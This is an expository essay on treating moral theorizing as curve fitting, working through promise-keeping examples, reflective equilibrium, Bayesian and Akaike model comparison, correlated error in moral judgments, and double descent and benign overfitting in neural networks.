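# Moral Theorizing as Curve Fitting: Overfitting and Underfitting Judgments About Cases

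## Moral principles as curves and judgments about cases as data

Moral philosophers usually test a proposed general principle of right and wrong against particular cases. If the principle permits an act that seems plainly wrong, they count that against it. Some philosophers compare this practice to curve fitting, the statistical task of finding a line or curve that describes a scatter of measurements. Judgments about cases correspond to the measurements, and moral principles to the curves. Because measurements contain errors, a curve that passes through every point is usually a poor guide to the next one. A moral principle that agrees with every judgment we now make may be a poor guide to new cases for the same reason.

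In the simplest kind of curve fitting, a scientist measures one quantity, y, at several values of another, x, and wants to predict y where nobody has measured it. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, and it will usually miss most of the points by a little. Longer equations do better on the points in hand. For any n points at different values of x, some equation of the form

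y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ₋₁x + aₙ

passes through all of them exactly. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, follows what happens when new measurements arrive. The old curve almost certainly misses them. A scientist who insists on a perfect fit must then move to a longer equation, whose curve may run quite differently away from the old points. Repeating the process brings no gradual approach to the truth, because each new curve bends to take in the errors of measurement along with everything else.

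### An example: keeping promises

Something similar can happen with principles about promises. The table below gives five situations and one person's judgment about each, where "break" means that breaking the promise is permissible. The table also shows three "curves". The first is the rule "keep every promise". The second adds two exceptions to that rule, one for when breaking the promise would prevent serious harm and one for when the promise was made under threat. The third is just a list of the five judgments.

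| Situation | Judgment | Keep every promise | Rule with two exceptions | Bare list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to return a book on Friday, when staying home would be nicer | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| A promise to help a colleague move house, when a better invitation arrives | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| A promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, when there are accident victims to help | Break | Keep | Break | Break |
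| A promise at knifepoint to bring a mugger more money tomorrow | Break | Keep | Break | Break |
| A promise to repaint a room for a disagreeable landlord | Break | Keep | Keep | Break |

The accident case comes from *The Right and the Good* (1930) by the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. Each entry in the second column is a *verdict*, a person's judgment, before applying a theory, about what is right, wrong, better or worse in a particular case. A *moral theory* is a set of principles that yields verdicts from descriptions of cases. Both rules are small moral theories. The list is not, because it yields no verdicts on unlisted cases, but it becomes one if we add an instruction to treat each new case like the listed case it most resembles.

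Suppose the tenant's verdict about the landlord was a mistake made in the heat of a quarrel. The one-line rule *underfits* because it is too simple to capture real patterns in the data, so it gets the accident and the mugger wrong. The list *overfits* because it matches the verdicts so closely that it reproduces the mistake, which makes it do worse on new cases. If the tenant later owes money to a disagreeable neighbour, the nearest case on the list is the landlord, so the list permits the tenant not to repay. The rule with two exceptions disagrees with one verdict in five, the mistaken one about the landlord.

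Much depends on that supposition. A tenant who thinks that bad landlords forfeit their claims would add a third exception and regard it as a discovery. The closeness of the fit cannot settle whether the exception is a discovery or an overfit. Settling that requires something else, such as knowledge of how the verdict arose or a preference for *parsimony*, that is, for theories with fewer independent principles, exceptions or adjustable parts.

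The kind of mistake the tenant made also matters. *Noise* is error that varies at random between cases or occasions, as a passing temper does, and a person can reduce it by judging again on a calmer day or by asking more people. *Correlated error* has a shared cause, so many similar verdicts are wrong together and collecting more of them does not help. The philosopher Nicholas Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, illustrates the difference with two compasses. The needle of the first wanders up to 90 degrees to either side of north, equally often each way, so anyone who watches it for long enough can find north by averaging the readings. The second is set to wander around the direction given by a single reading of the first. It is better than nothing, but averaging its readings reveals only the direction it was set to. If everyone in a village grew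 up believing that promises to outsiders do not count, a thousand of the villagers' verdicts about outsiders are like a thousand readings of the second compass.

### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method in moral philosophy already involves a trade-off of this kind. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American political philosopher John Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable procedure that can decide between competing interests in at least some cases, and whether rational inquiry can show that it is reasonable. His model was inductive logic, the rules scientists use to support claims with evidence. His early approach leaned towards foundations, beliefs that support others without needing support themselves. *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* describes a later move towards coherence, where beliefs are justified by supporting one another.

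The mature version appears in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, under the name *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they agree. The economist Robin Hanson (2002) quotes the relevant passages in *Why Health Is Not Special*. Rawls first sets aside verdicts that people reach hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He then compares the remaining verdicts with candidate principles, and where they clash, either may be revised. Rawls writes that a person may revise a verdict to fit the principles, especially if they find an explanation for the deviation that undermines their confidence in the original verdict. In the promise example, the quarrel is such an explanation, so the landlord verdict is dropped. Nothing comparable undermines the verdict about the accident, so the one-line rule has to change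 to fit it.

Reflective equilibrium values both fit with verdicts and a systematic theory, so it lets a philosopher give up either a verdict or a principle when the two conflict. But Rawls's instructions don't specify how many verdicts a simpler theory is worth. Hanson uses this gap to explain why people who share the same verdicts and follow the method can still reach different conclusions. They may differ in their *prior*, which is how probable they judge a theory to be before counting the verdicts in question, and in how much error they expect. Someone who strongly favours a principle beforehand and expects large, correlated errors will keep the principle even when it conflicts with many verdicts. Someone who has no particular preference for simple theories and thinks errors are small or rare will accept nearly every verdict at face value.

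### How the comparison developed

Ross had used the language of data two decades before Rawls's *Outline*. In the chapter *What Makes Right Acts Right?* he called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics" and compared them to the sense perceptions on which a natural science rests. He was arguing against two simple theories. Immanuel Kant would not let duties such as relieving distress override the duty to keep a promise, and the accident case counts against him. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Against Moore, Ross imagined a promise that would bring one person 1,000 units of good if kept, but would bring somebody else 1,001 units if broken. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise, but Ross thought that only a much larger gain could justify that. As curves, both theories miss the data, because Kant's gives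 promises too much weight and Moore's gives them too little.

In their place, Ross offered a list of what he called prima facie duties, considerations that count in favour of an act but that other considerations can outweigh. They include keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, gratitude, helping others and not injuring them. He answered the complaint that the list had no system by saying that loyalty to the facts is worth more than "a hastily reached simplicity". This is a warning against underfitting. It set him apart from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), wanted philosophers to systematize and correct common moral thought.

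Ross took less care to avoid the opposite danger, overfitting. He would reject a conviction only when it clashed with other convictions that survived reflection better, and never because a theory required it. He also left the weights of the duties to judgment in each situation, apart from some rough rankings, such as that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. This is like using an equation whose coefficients we may reset at every point, which can fit almost any set of judgments.

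Hanson restated reflective equilibrium as curve fitting in the full statistical sense by adding an error process. He paired each candidate set of principles with an account of how and why judgments about cases deviate from it, and evaluated the two together. He argued that our feelings about health care evolved partly as a way of showing loyalty to allies, so he proposed fitting principles to judgments from less suspect areas and then applying them to medicine. Beckstead, who credits Hanson with the idea, extended it from medicine to moral philosophy as a whole and asked what follows if moral errors are widespread and correlated.

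Williamson extended the curve-fitting analogy further, to philosophical method in general, though his main examples concern the nature of knowledge and the meaning of words. He treats a verdict on an imaginary case as an attempted measurement of whether some statement about the case is true. His particular contribution is to explain how flexible theories make bad data hard to detect. A mistaken verdict conflicts visibly with an inflexible theory, which gives philosophers reason to recheck it. If they add a clause for every awkward case instead, the theory fits the mistaken verdict too, and they get no warning that it was wrong.

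In *Moral Overfitting*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Audrey Powers charges the everyday practice of ethics, including its use of trolley cases, with overfitting. Powers distinguishes moral laws, which help to make acts right or wrong, from moral models, which only predict which acts are right or wrong from a description of the situation. A model can be useful even if it is simplified and strictly false. Beckstead had applied the worry about overfitting to ethics more than a decade earlier, though Powers writes that nobody had yet done so.

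### What corresponds to what

Beckstead uses a table to compare an example from physics, the path of a dropped ball, with moral philosophy. The moral theories in the table include utilitarianism (do what produces the most well-being), Kantianism, contractualism (follow principles that people could agree on) and pluralistic deontology, the family to which Ross's list of duties belongs.

| | Dropped ball | Moral philosophy |
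|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses about the phenomena | Different paths the ball might take | Particular versions of utilitarianism, Kantianism, contractualism, pluralistic deontology and so on |
| Hypotheses about error processes | Measurements are right on average and within one inch 95% of the time | Causes of past moral errors; cognitive and moral biases; biases behind inconsistent judgments in important philosophical cases |
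| Observations | Recorded positions of the ball at different times | Intuitions about cases or general principles, and any other relevant observations |
| Background theory | The ball never bounces above its starting height and moves along a continuous path | Theories about the nature of morality, or moral theory accepted beforehand |

An *intuition* here is a judgment, about a case or a general principle, that seems true in itself, so verdicts are one kind of intuition. Hanson counts only intuitions about cases as data and assigns any other reason for favouring a principle to the prior, which is how likely the principle is before the data are considered. Counting intuitions about principles as data instead affects how reasons are classified more than the outcome, provided that nobody counts a principle's appeal twice, as data and in the prior.

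Beckstead says the table is more than an analogy. On his view, intuitions are a kind of data, and our confidence in moral theories should respond to them by the same rules that govern confidence in any other hypothesis. Morality has too many dimensions for a flat graph, so he imagines a space with an axis for each consideration that seems relevant, such as total well-being, equality, fairness or the number of people, and one more axis for how good the outcome is. A moral theory is then a surface in that space. He concedes that nobody could carry out the calculation directly, and he recommends applying the standards of reasoning behind it informally.

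A critic of the literal claim has to find a row of the table where the moral entry is missing or is the wrong kind of thing. Williamson, who is content to call the comparison an analogy, points out a different weakness, which is that complexity is hard to measure. Statisticians can often count the adjustable numbers in an equation, but in most of philosophy the count depends on half-arbitrary choices about what to treat as a separate part. For example, the promise rule above has two exceptions, for harm and for threats, but a lawyer could replace them with one, "unless there is sufficient excuse". The new rule is shorter but no simpler, because applying it requires working out all the same detail to decide which excuses are sufficient.

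*Moral realists* and *anti-realists* disagree about what the curve should be close to. Realists hold that there are moral truths for a theory to get right, and they count a verdict as an error if it departs from those truths. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths and need another account of error, such as a departure from what a person would judge when calm and well informed. Powers assumes realism for simplicity but doubts that the project strictly needs it.

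How much the comparison with curve fitting should change anyone's moral views depends on three questions it leaves open. The first is how noisy judgments about cases are, and how often their errors share a cause. Psychological experiments, the record of past moral opinion, and proofs that common convictions contradict each other all bear on this. The second is whether the moral truth is simple, since a preference for smooth curves leads away from the truth if the true curve has many bends. Most of the evidence on this is philosophical argument. The third is how fitted principles perform on new cases. Statistical theory describes this in general terms, while thought experiments about strange situations and AI systems that learn values from a limited set of examples provide particular instances of a principle applied to a case unlike those that shaped it.

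## The statistical argument for simpler moral principles

A curve that passes through every measurement predicts badly because it has to bend to reach the mistaken ones, and the bends affect its course everywhere else. Suppose that y always equals x, and that a scientist measures y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Four readings are correct, but the one at x = 3 comes out as 4. Williamson's recipe for a perfect fit, a polynomial whose highest power of x is one less than the number of readings, gives

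y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5)/4

This curve predicts 16 at x = 6 and 52 at x = 7, where the true values are 6 and 7, so an error of one unit in the data has led to errors of 10 and 45. The best-fitting straight line misses all five readings but predicts 6.2 and 7.2. The polynomial's error grows so quickly because its highest power of x dominates far from the data, and the coefficient of that term depends entirely on the one bad reading.

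### Bias, variance and noise

The straight line did well partly because the truth was a straight line. Had the truth been curved, the line would have missed it in the same places however many readings the scientist took. A standard formula separates these two ways of going wrong. Imagine that many scientists each collect their own data, fit the same type of curve and predict y at one chosen value of x. Let Y be the prediction, which differs from scientist to scientist, let T be a new measurement at that x, and let E stand for an average. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, writes the average squared error as

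E(T − Y)² = E(T − E T)² + (E T − E Y)² + E(Y − E Y)²

The first term on the right is the irreducible noise, the scatter in the measurements, which no curve can remove. The second is the bias, the squared gap between the average measurement and the average prediction. The third is the variance, which reflects how far the predictions scatter because each scientist fitted different data. Underfitting shows up mainly as bias and overfitting mainly as variance.

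Suppose people rate how wrong it is to break a certain promise on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. A simple theory always predicts 7, while a flexible theory predicts whatever rating the last person gave. Noise in the ratings adds 4 to the expected squared error of both theories. The simple theory adds a squared bias of 1 and no variance, for a total of 5, and the flexible theory adds no bias and a variance of 4, for a total of 8. The simple theory therefore predicts better when ratings are this noisy. If people agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the totals would be 1.25 for the simple theory and 0.5 for the flexible one, so the flexible theory would predict better.

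This formula has two limits in ethics. It measures success at predicting further ratings, so if the average rating is mistaken, a theory with no bias in this sense reproduces the mistake. It also works only with ratings or degrees of confidence. Many verdicts are yes-or-no, and comparing theories on those takes a different calculation. Heskes proves that no equally clean split exists when we score predictions simply as right or wrong. Scatter can even help under that scoring, because a theory whose usual answer is wrong does better if it sometimes gives a different one.

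### Twenty verdicts about promises

Suppose someone gives 20 verdicts about promises. A simple rule requires people to keep a promise unless breaking it would prevent serious harm or they made it under threat. It matches 17 of the verdicts. In the other three cases, the rule forbids breaking the promise, but the person thinks breaking it is permissible. Those promises are to repaint a room for a disagreeable landlord, to repay a small loan to a rich cousin, and to work a full month's notice for an employer. A more complex rule matches all 20 verdicts by adding exceptions for promises to disagreeable people, to people who would never miss the money, and to employers.

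Let e be the chance that any one verdict is wrong, and assume for now that the errors are independent. If the simple rule is true, the person got 17 verdicts right and three wrong, which has probability (1 − e)¹⁷e³. If the complex rule is true, the person got all 20 right, which has probability (1 − e)²⁰. Statisticians call these probabilities the *likelihoods* of the two rules. Dividing the second by the first gives

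((1 − e)/e)³

The verdicts favour the complex rule by 6,859 to 1 at an error rate of 5%, by 64 to 1 at 20%, and by about 12.7 to 1 at 30%. At 50% they are no better than coin tosses and favour neither rule. Beckstead illustrates this dependence on the error rate with two extreme cases. A scientist who gets the readings from God can reject any curve that misses one of them, while a scientist whose instrument displays "6" whatever happens must rely on prior beliefs alone.

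Between those extremes, both the prior and the verdicts matter. Bayes's theorem combines them by multiplication:

odds after the verdicts = odds before the verdicts × ratio of likelihoods

Beckstead's prior combines background knowledge, general standards such as a preference for simplicity, and hunches. Suppose that each added exception makes a rule ten times less probable beforehand, so that the complex rule starts 1,000 to 1 behind. At an error rate of 5%, the complex rule still ends up more probable, by about 7 to 1. At 20%, the simpler rule is more probable, by about 16 to 1. The two are equally probable at an error rate of one in 11, or about 9%, because each exception then improves the fit by a factor of 10, which exactly offsets the reduction in prior probability.

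The result at a 20% error rate is less surprising than it looks, because someone who errs that often gets four verdicts in 20 wrong on average. Even the true rule would usually disagree with about four of the verdicts, so a rule that disagrees with three fits them as well as the true rule could be expected to.

The error rate has to come from evidence other than these 20 verdicts, such as experiments on how stable moral judgments are. Anyone who assumed the complex rule and estimated the error rate from its misses would get zero, because that rule fits all 20 verdicts.

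### Akaike's criterion

The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed another way to charge for complexity in 1973. His criterion gives each model the score

2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach by adjusting them. The lower score is better. A model with many parameters looks better on the data used to fit it than it will on new data, because some of its parameters have adapted to noise. Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, the first term corrects for this on average, so the score estimates how well the model will predict. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that this helps to explain and justify scientists' preference for simple theories. The attraction of their argument is that it doesn't require the world itself to be simple. Even if the true curve is complicated, a simpler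 one may predict better when the data are few and noisy.

If we treat each moral exception as one parameter, the three exceptions add 6 to the score but also lower it by twice the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table compares this with the Bayesian calculation.

| Error rate | Likelihood ratio for the complex rule | Bayesian result, at a factor of 10 per exception | Gain in Akaike's score, against a charge of 6 |
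|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,859 | Complex rule wins by 7 to 1 | 17.7, so complex rule wins |
| 20% | 64 | Simple rule wins by 16 to 1 | 8.3, so complex rule wins |
| 30% | 12.7 | Simple rule wins by 79 to 1 | 5.1, so simple rule wins |

The methods disagree at a 20% error rate because the Bayesian calculation penalizes each exception by a factor of 10, while Akaike's criterion penalizes it by a factor of about 2.72. Akaike's criterion therefore favors the complex rule until the error rate reaches about 27%. The Bayesian calculation estimates which rule is more likely to be true, whereas Akaike's criterion estimates which will better predict the next verdicts. A moral philosopher therefore can't use statistics alone to decide how many mismatched verdicts justify an exception.

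The factor of 10 was an assumption, and whether simple moral theories deserve a higher prior is a philosophical question. The more error there is in moral judgments, the more people should rely on their priors, whatever those favour. Someone like Ross, who expected morality to be complicated, could learn that error is widespread and still keep the complicated theory. Beckstead's advice also depends on the person's prior. He imagines someone torn between pluralistic deontology, which lists separate duties, and rule consequentialism, which tells people to follow the rules that would have the best results. If that person already values simplicity and then learns that moral errors are common, they should move towards rule consequentialism.

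### The price of choosing exceptions afterwards

Exceptions to a moral rule are parameters only in a loose sense. A scientist can adjust the slope of a line by small amounts, whereas a rule either has an exception for landlords or lacks one. People also tend to choose exceptions after seeing which verdicts the rule gets wrong, and this freedom adds to the risk of overfitting.

In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014), the statistician Ryan Tibshirani examines a similar problem. A researcher has many variables that might predict an outcome, tries different combinations and keeps the few variables that fit best. The final equation has only a few coefficients, but searching through the other variables gave the researcher extra chances to fit noise. Tibshirani asks how many effective parameters the search adds. According to *Degrees of Freedom* (2023), he proved that the effective number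 of parameters is larger than the number of coefficients kept, at least when the candidate variables are uncorrelated.

The same thing can happen with promises. Suppose 50 features of a situation could each serve as the basis for an exception, which gives 19,600 ways to choose three. Suppose also that, before we consider the verdicts, the rules with three exceptions are together as probable as the simple rule, and all equally probable as one another. Any particular one is then 1/19,600 as probable as the simple rule. At an error rate of 5%, the verdicts raise its relative probability by a factor of only 6,859, so the simple rule remains about three times as probable even though the verdicts are fairly reliable. This reduction for the number of possible sets would not apply if a philosopher had predicted the three exceptions before hearing the verdicts.

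### When the errors share a cause

The landlord, the cousin and the employer all have more money or power than the person who made the promise. Suppose that whoever judged the cases resents people like that, and that this resentment produced all three verdicts. The simple rule's three misses then count as one. If the chance of such a distortion is 5%, the likelihood ratio in favour of the complex rule falls from 6,859 to 19. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the complex rule, the simple rule is then about 53 times as probable as the complex one.

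A defender of the exceptions could merge them into one, for promises to the rich and powerful. The merged exception carries a penalty of only one factor of 10, so the revised rule leads by about 2 to 1. The pattern in the misses fits two explanations equally, that the person is biased against the powerful or that promises to the powerful really do differ morally. We would need evidence from outside the pattern to decide between them, such as whether the same person judges differently after making peace with the landlord.

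More opinions would help if people's errors were independent. If five people each misjudge 20% of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority view is wrong only about 6% of the time. If the 20 majority verdicts follow the original pattern, the rule with three separate exceptions is favored by about 4 to 1, even though it was disfavored by 16 to 1 on one person's verdicts. But if all five share the resentment, the majority verdicts will reflect it too, and averaging cannot correct it, as with Beckstead's second compass.

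Beckstead gives a similar example from mathematics, in which a test tells us whether a function is continuous but fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, 100 runs on one function will give about 80 correct answers, and we can be very confident in the majority answer. But if the test always fails on certain types of function and we don't know which, repeating it soon stops helping.

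Beckstead has seen philosophers reject the utilitarian view of value mainly because they feel that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. He thinks one such objection should not persuade anyone who previously saw much in favour of the theory. A critic can reply that we react the same way if we replace the headaches with toothaches or sprained ankles, so the theory seems to miss a whole section of the curve, not just one point. Beckstead agrees that this would be strong evidence against the theory if the errors in our judgments about these cases were independent. But if something distorts our judgment about headaches, such as a poor grasp of very large numbers, it probably distorts our judgment about toothaches too, and the extra cases add almost no evidence. He therefore asks critics for several different kinds of counterexample.

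This reply justifies discounting the repetitions, but the first case keeps whatever weight it had. A correct verdict about headaches would also recur in every variant, so the recurrence is no reason to think that the original verdict was mistaken.

### How much one counterexample should count

Some philosophers would object that a theory can be no more plausible than its least plausible implication. Beckstead accepts this only in the sense that a theory cannot be more probable than any claim it implies, which follows from the laws of probability. But the probability of the claim has to take account of all the evidence, including the evidence for the theory.

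He imagines a counterexample produced by a process that is right 60% of the time. If the counterexample were all the evidence we had, any theory that conflicts with it could have at most a 40% chance of being true. But suppose other evidence had already made the theory 90% probable, and that the counterexample's verdict is correct if the theory is false. Bayes's theorem then lowers the theory's probability to about 86%. The verdict is now only about 14% likely to be correct, so the theory is still no more probable than its implication that the verdict is wrong. Five independent counterexamples of this quality would leave the theory at about 54%.

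Philosophers who dropped theories at the first counterexample would do badly even if their verdicts were much more reliable. If they made 20 verdicts, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong about 64% of the time, so they would reject the true theory more often than they kept it. Williamson calls such methods *error-fragile*, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because a single mistake can do lasting damage.

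Beckstead does think that one counterexample can sometimes sink a theory that works well elsewhere. He describes three features that together are often enough:

- The theory's implication is very different from what its authors intended.
- The case is very different from those they considered when they built the theory.
- The case is an ordinary one about which people have firm opinions, or closely resembles one.

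His example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit and concerns average utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if its average well-being is higher. In Hell One, a number of people suffer terribly. Hell Two contains the same people plus many others who suffer slightly less. Suppose Hell One has 10 people at a well-being of −100 and Hell Two adds 1,000 people at −99. The average rises from −100 to about −99, so average utilitarianism implies that Hell Two is better, although it contains 100 times as much suffering.

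Beckstead suggests that people find the theory attractive because it seems to capture the thought that quality matters more than quantity. They had that thought while imagining people whose lives go well. In curve-fitting terms, they fitted the theory only to points above zero. Although the hells are strange, nearly everyone is sure of the judgment involved, which is that, other things being equal, it is bad to add people whose lives are bad.

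The third condition matters a great deal here because it makes the error rate very low. A verdict with a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong multiplies the odds against a theory by 999. Five independent verdicts, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, multiply them by 1,024, so the one firm verdict counts about as much as all five together. A bizarre case that left people unsure would also be unlike the cases the theory was built on, but it would not count as heavily.

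### Why counting parameters is not enough

All of these calculations penalize complexity by counting something, and the count can be a misleading measure of complexity. Williamson's example is a set of points that lie exactly on a cubic curve (one whose highest power of x is three). A sine wave can also pass through them if its peaks are close enough together. The cubic has four adjustable numbers, or parameters, while the sine wave has only three, for its height, frequency and starting position. Always choosing the curve with fewer parameters would therefore mean choosing the wave, which a scientist would find bizarre without some reason to expect waves.

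*Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (Jin and Yuan, 2024) recounts an old physicists' joke about flexible models. In 1953, Enrico Fermi criticised a model of Freeman Dyson's by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann: "With four parameters I can fit an elephant". *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) describes a smooth function that can reproduce any set of data, including pictures and sounds, to any precision by adjusting a single parameter. The parameter can have as many decimal places as needed, and its digits store the data, so the function doesn't summarise the data.

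*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that "prefer the simpler model" has no definite meaning until we choose a language for describing models. Classical learning theory avoids this problem by measuring the *capacity* of a family of curves, meaning how many different patterns of data the family could fit. The family y = sin(αx) has one parameter, α, but infinite capacity by the usual measure. Capacity, unlike the number of parameters, has a proven connection to success on new data, though some very large neural networks fit their data exactly and still predict well.

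Capacity also gives a way to measure the problem with the lawyer's rule, "keep a promise unless there is sufficient excuse". Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can form 1,048,576 patterns. The simple rule and the complex rule each match exactly one, while the excuse rule can match all of them because nobody has specified which excuses are sufficient. If the excuse rule makes every pattern equally likely, the 20 actual verdicts had about a one in a million chance under it. At an error rate of 20%, the simple rule's likelihood is about 190 times higher, even though it misses three verdicts. A defender of the excuse rule can avoid this penalty by listing the sufficient excuses in advance, but each listed excuse is then an exception that carries its own penalty.

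## What very large neural networks show about fitting data exactly

Very large neural networks seem to break the rule that a model that fits its data perfectly will predict new cases badly. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step to reduce the function's errors on a set of examples. In a 2016 experiment discussed in Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels. The networks matched the labels, so they had enough weights to memorise noise. Yet the same kinds of network classified new images well after training on real labels. If a perfect fit need not ruin prediction, a moral theory that agrees with every verdict may be less suspect than the comparison with curve fitting suggests.

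### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied how error changes as models grow. In one experiment, they trained a model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model added up randomly chosen waves, each with an adjustable coefficient. As they added waves, the error on new images first fell and then rose, as the classical trade-off between bias and variance predicts. The error peaked at 10,000 waves, one for each image, where the model first matched all its training data but was useless for classifying new digits. With still more waves, the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. This fall, rise and second fall is called *double descent*. The same pattern appeared in small neural networks and in random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees.

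In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image classifiers of many sizes on pictures in ten categories, replacing up to 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones. When all the labels were correct, the error on new pictures levelled off around the size at which the networks could first match every training label, but when some were wrong, the error peaked there. More wrong labels moved the peak towards larger networks, because a network needs more weights to memorise them. Beyond the peak the error fell again, although the networks still reproduced the wrong labels. On a set with 100 categories, a peak appeared even when no labels had been replaced.

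The peak in error means that more training data can make a model worse. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000, because the extra samples moved the peak towards models of their size. Much of this effect disappears if researchers stop training at the best moment, before the network has matched all its examples.

### How an exact fit can predict well

A small example shows how this can happen. Take the five readings from the previous section, where y really equals x but the reading at x = 3 came out as 4. Suppose the scientist took each reading on a different day and allows a separate correction for each day:

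y = wx + c

Here w is the slope and c is the correction for that day, so there are six adjustable numbers for five readings. Any slope, whether 1 or 100, now fits the readings perfectly because the corrections can make up the difference, so the data alone cannot determine the slope.

The choice therefore depends on a further rule. A common one is to pick the solution with the smallest *norm*, which here means the smallest sum of squares, w² + c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄² + c₅². With a slope of 0, the corrections equal the readings and the sum is 62. With a slope of 1, only the third day needs a correction and the sum is 2. The smallest possible sum is about 1.93, at a slope of 58/56, or about 1.04. The correction for the third day is then 0.89, which accounts for most of the bad reading's error, and the other four corrections are all smaller than 0.2 in size. A new day has no correction yet, so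 the prediction for it depends only on the slope.

| Method | Adjustable numbers | Readings missed | Prediction at x = 6 | Prediction at x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial through every reading | 5 | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| Best straight line | 2 | 5 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Slope with daily corrections, smallest norm | 6 | 0 | 6.2 | 7.25 |

The method with the most adjustable numbers fits the data exactly and predicts about as well as the straight line. Like the polynomial, it fits the errors in the data, but those errors distort its predictions only where new cases rarely fall.

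Training can make this kind of selection by default. In linear models with more weights than examples, the usual training method, gradient descent, reaches the smallest-norm solution if all the weights start at zero. Belkin and colleagues found that the norm of their fitted models was largest at the peak and fell as they added more waves. They also fitted curves to ten points with 40 and then 4,000 building blocks. The larger model gave the smoother curve because there was a larger set of exact fits to select from. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the peak has effectively only one way to fit the data, so forcing it to match wrong labels ruins its overall shape. Their blog post about the work shows a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, that passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely.

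### When overfitting is harmless

*Benign overfitting* means fitting noisy training data exactly while still predicting new data well. Bartlett, Long and colleagues proved when this happens in a simple setting in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). Each example is a list of features, its outcome is a weighted sum of those features plus noise, and the fitted model uses the smallest-norm weights that match every training example.

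The theorem ranks the independent directions in which examples can differ by how much they vary along each. A few important directions, k of them, come first, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Up to constant factors, noise in the data adds an expected error equal to the variance of the noise multiplied by

k/n + n/R

where R is the effective number of minor directions. If the examples vary equally along all the minor directions, R is simply how many there are. The k/n part is the familiar cost of estimating k weights from n examples. The n/R part is the cost of absorbing the noise, and it is small only when the minor directions far outnumber the examples. With 100 examples, five important directions and 10,000 equal minor ones, the sum is 0.05 + 0.01. With 1,000 minor directions, the cost of absorbing the noise rises tenfold, to 0.1.

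The combined effect of the minor directions must also stay small, or they absorb the real pattern along with the noise. If the scientist in the example with daily corrections measures the corrections in units ten times as large, the same correction takes a number one-tenth the size and adds less to the norm. The smallest-norm solution still fits the old readings perfectly, but its slope falls to 0.37 and its prediction at x = 6 is only 2.2.

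Bartlett and colleagues assume that the true relationship is linear and say their result does not apply directly to deep networks. Later work has extended the theory. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), whether overfitting is benign can depend on how the data are distributed, even when the rule for choosing among perfect fits stays the same. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), concludes that there is still no full theory of double descent. It identifies the number of examples and the strength of the signal relative to the noise as critical to whether overfitting does harm.

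In practice, fitting noise usually makes predictions somewhat worse. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) introduced the term *tempered overfitting* for models that predict much better than chance but worse than they could have, and found that many networks in ordinary use fit this description. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves for one type of network that overfitting is tempered when each example has a single feature and becomes benign as the number of features grows. Choosing the simplest perfect fit doesn't solve the problem. Harel (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, cites a proof by Naren Manoj and Nathan Srebro that the shortest computer program that matches a noisy data set shows tempered overfitting.

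### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of a learning method to settle on simple functions among those that fit the data. The norm is one measure of simplicity. Another is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function. No general method can compute that length, so researchers use substitutes such as the compressed file size of a trained network.

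Researchers can write a function with yes-or-no inputs and outputs as a string of 0s and 1s that lists its answer to every possible input. Seven yes-or-no features of a promise, for example, give 128 possible situations, so the string has 128 digits. Lempel-Ziv complexity counts the distinct patterns needed to build the string. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) describes it as the basis of Zip compression. A rule that depends only on whether someone would be harmed gives a repetitive string and a low score, while 128 unrelated verdicts give a high one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews experiments that set networks' weights at random and scored the resulting functions by this measure. The networks were exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, so some of the bias toward simple functions exists before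 training.

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of learning. Double descent appeared in research papers as early as 1989, and simple linear models show it too. He recommends a flexible family of functions with a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a *soft inductive bias*. One of his examples is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows for higher powers of x, so that it uses those powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data.

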